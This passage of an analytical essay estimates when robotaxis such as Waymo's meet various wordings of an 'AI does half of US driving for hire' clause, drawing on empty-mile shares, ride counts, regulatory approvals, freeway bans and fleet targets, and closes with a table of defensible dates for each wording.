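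Empty driving also raises the cost. In the third quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second, so the cars drove 1.92 miles for each passenger mile instead of 1.70. At a constant cost per mile driven, this raised the cost per passenger mile by 13%. Hubbard suggests three possible reasons: the fleet grew faster than demand, cars were preparing for service in new areas, or Waymo positioned cars less efficiently while freeways were partly closed to them. Only the first would be a lasting problem, and only if demand failed to catch up.

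A fair test has to count the same things for human drivers. Uber and Lyft drivers also drive without passengers between trips, and usually pay for their own car and fuel. The judge should therefore compare the full cost of a passenger mile for both, including the vehicle, insurance, cleaning and any remote help.

The cost of human drivers may also change as robotaxis spread. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that Los Angeles drivers had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The lower earnings may simply reflect fewer hours, and something other than Waymo may have contributed. But if drivers' pay per mile falls, robotaxis will have to become even cheaper to pass a test that compares them with human drivers at current prices.

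If development costs count, the clause with the cost condition has not yet been met. If they don't, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether it has. Lenders' willingness to provide a $5 billion loan in October suggests that they expect repayment, which is weak evidence about what a ride costs today.

### Permission and expansion, one place at a time

The invented economy has one legal date for all transport, but real permission varies by place and type of road. A forecaster should therefore divide driving for hire into smaller groups before applying the procedure. In mid-August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion that brought Waymo's territory to 18 counties. By November, another state agency had banned Waymo from freeways in all 18, so city streets and freeways in the same county need different dates.

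Permission is also a poor measure of how much driving AI does. After the August approval, the area covered by Waymo's reports to the regulator grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298, but Waymo said it would expand gradually, and the regulator redacts the number of trips in each tract. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company announced a large increase in its service area within a week. The adoption clause depends on how many people ride in robotaxis, which a map of the service area doesn't show.

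Other markets are further behind. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company plans to start by mapping a city's streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. The US clauses don't cover Germany, but a clause about the world's drivers would need separate dates for Germany and every other large market.

Some companies may also choose to go slowly. Yildirim (2026) reports in *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, thinks robotaxis should spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, to avoid a public backlash. Uber still expects to commit over $10 billion to autonomous vehicles in the coming years. It offered them in seven cities in August and planned to reach as many as 15 by the end of 2026. This voluntary delay belongs under L, because neither the law nor the technology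 requires it. It could prevent a legal delay if a faster rollout would have provoked new bans.

Lifting the freeway ban tomorrow would not make the adoption clause true, because there would still be too few cars. Transport in the invented economy likewise faces another obstacle once one is removed.

### How much of the driving robotaxis do

The adoption clause depends on robotaxis' share of all driving for hire, and Waymo's ride counts are only part of what is needed to calculate it. The company's figure of 400,000 rides a week in February covered the whole country, while the figure of 357,000 a week in September covered only California, so the lower number doesn't mean that Waymo shrank.

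If Waymo gives twice as many rides nationwide as in California, it gives about 37 million a year. Lyft alone reported 828 million rides in 2024, so Waymo's total would be less than 5% of Lyft's, before counting Uber or taxis. Other companies' robotaxis also count towards the clause, but they would have to give far more rides than Waymo to bring the total near half of all rides. The clause is therefore not yet met, and better data would not change that.

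Estimating when it might change is harder. To match half of Lyft's 2024 total, Waymo would need about 11 times as many rides. Its California rides grew by 50% in the year to September, and at that rate it would need about six years. Waymo plans to expand its fleet much faster than that. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports a target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. If rides grew as fast as the planned fleet and kept up that pace, Waymo would need less than two years. Reaching half of the whole market would take longer in either case, because Uber is larger than Lyft.

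The third quarter gives reason to doubt that rides will grow as fast as the number of cars. Waymo's miles in California rose by 18% from the previous quarter, but its rides fell by 3%, mostly because July and August were weak. A clause that counted miles would have shown rapid progress while robotaxis carried fewer people. Rides are a better measure, and passenger hours would be better still, since a driver spends much longer on an airport trip than on one across the neighbourhood.

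Some robotaxi rides may also replace walking or a bus instead of a human driver. Such rides would raise AI's share of all rides without taking over any of the work drivers did in 2025. A strict judge would have to estimate how many there were, for example by asking riders how they would otherwise have travelled.

### Which wording moves the date most

| Wording | Defensible date |
|---|---|
| AI can drive a paying passenger across part of a city | October 2020 |
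| AI can do half of US driving for hire | September 2026 |
| AI can do half of it at no more than human cost, including development | Not yet |
| Enough robotaxis exist to do half of it | Not yet |
| AI does half of it | Not yet |

Replacing "can do" with "does" probably moves the date most. If the threshold stays at half of the country's driving, the date moves from September 2026 to at least 2028 even if rides grow as fast as Waymo's planned fleet, and to well into the 2030s if they grow as they recently have in California. The largest shift that has already happened came from raising the threshold from one ride to half, which moved the feasibility date by almost six years.

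The cost condition could matter as much as either, but nobody can date it without knowing what Waymo spends on a ride. Geography could also matter a great deal, because Waymo concentrates its cars in a few cities. "AI does half of the driving for hire in at least one US city" could come true years before the same statement about the whole country.
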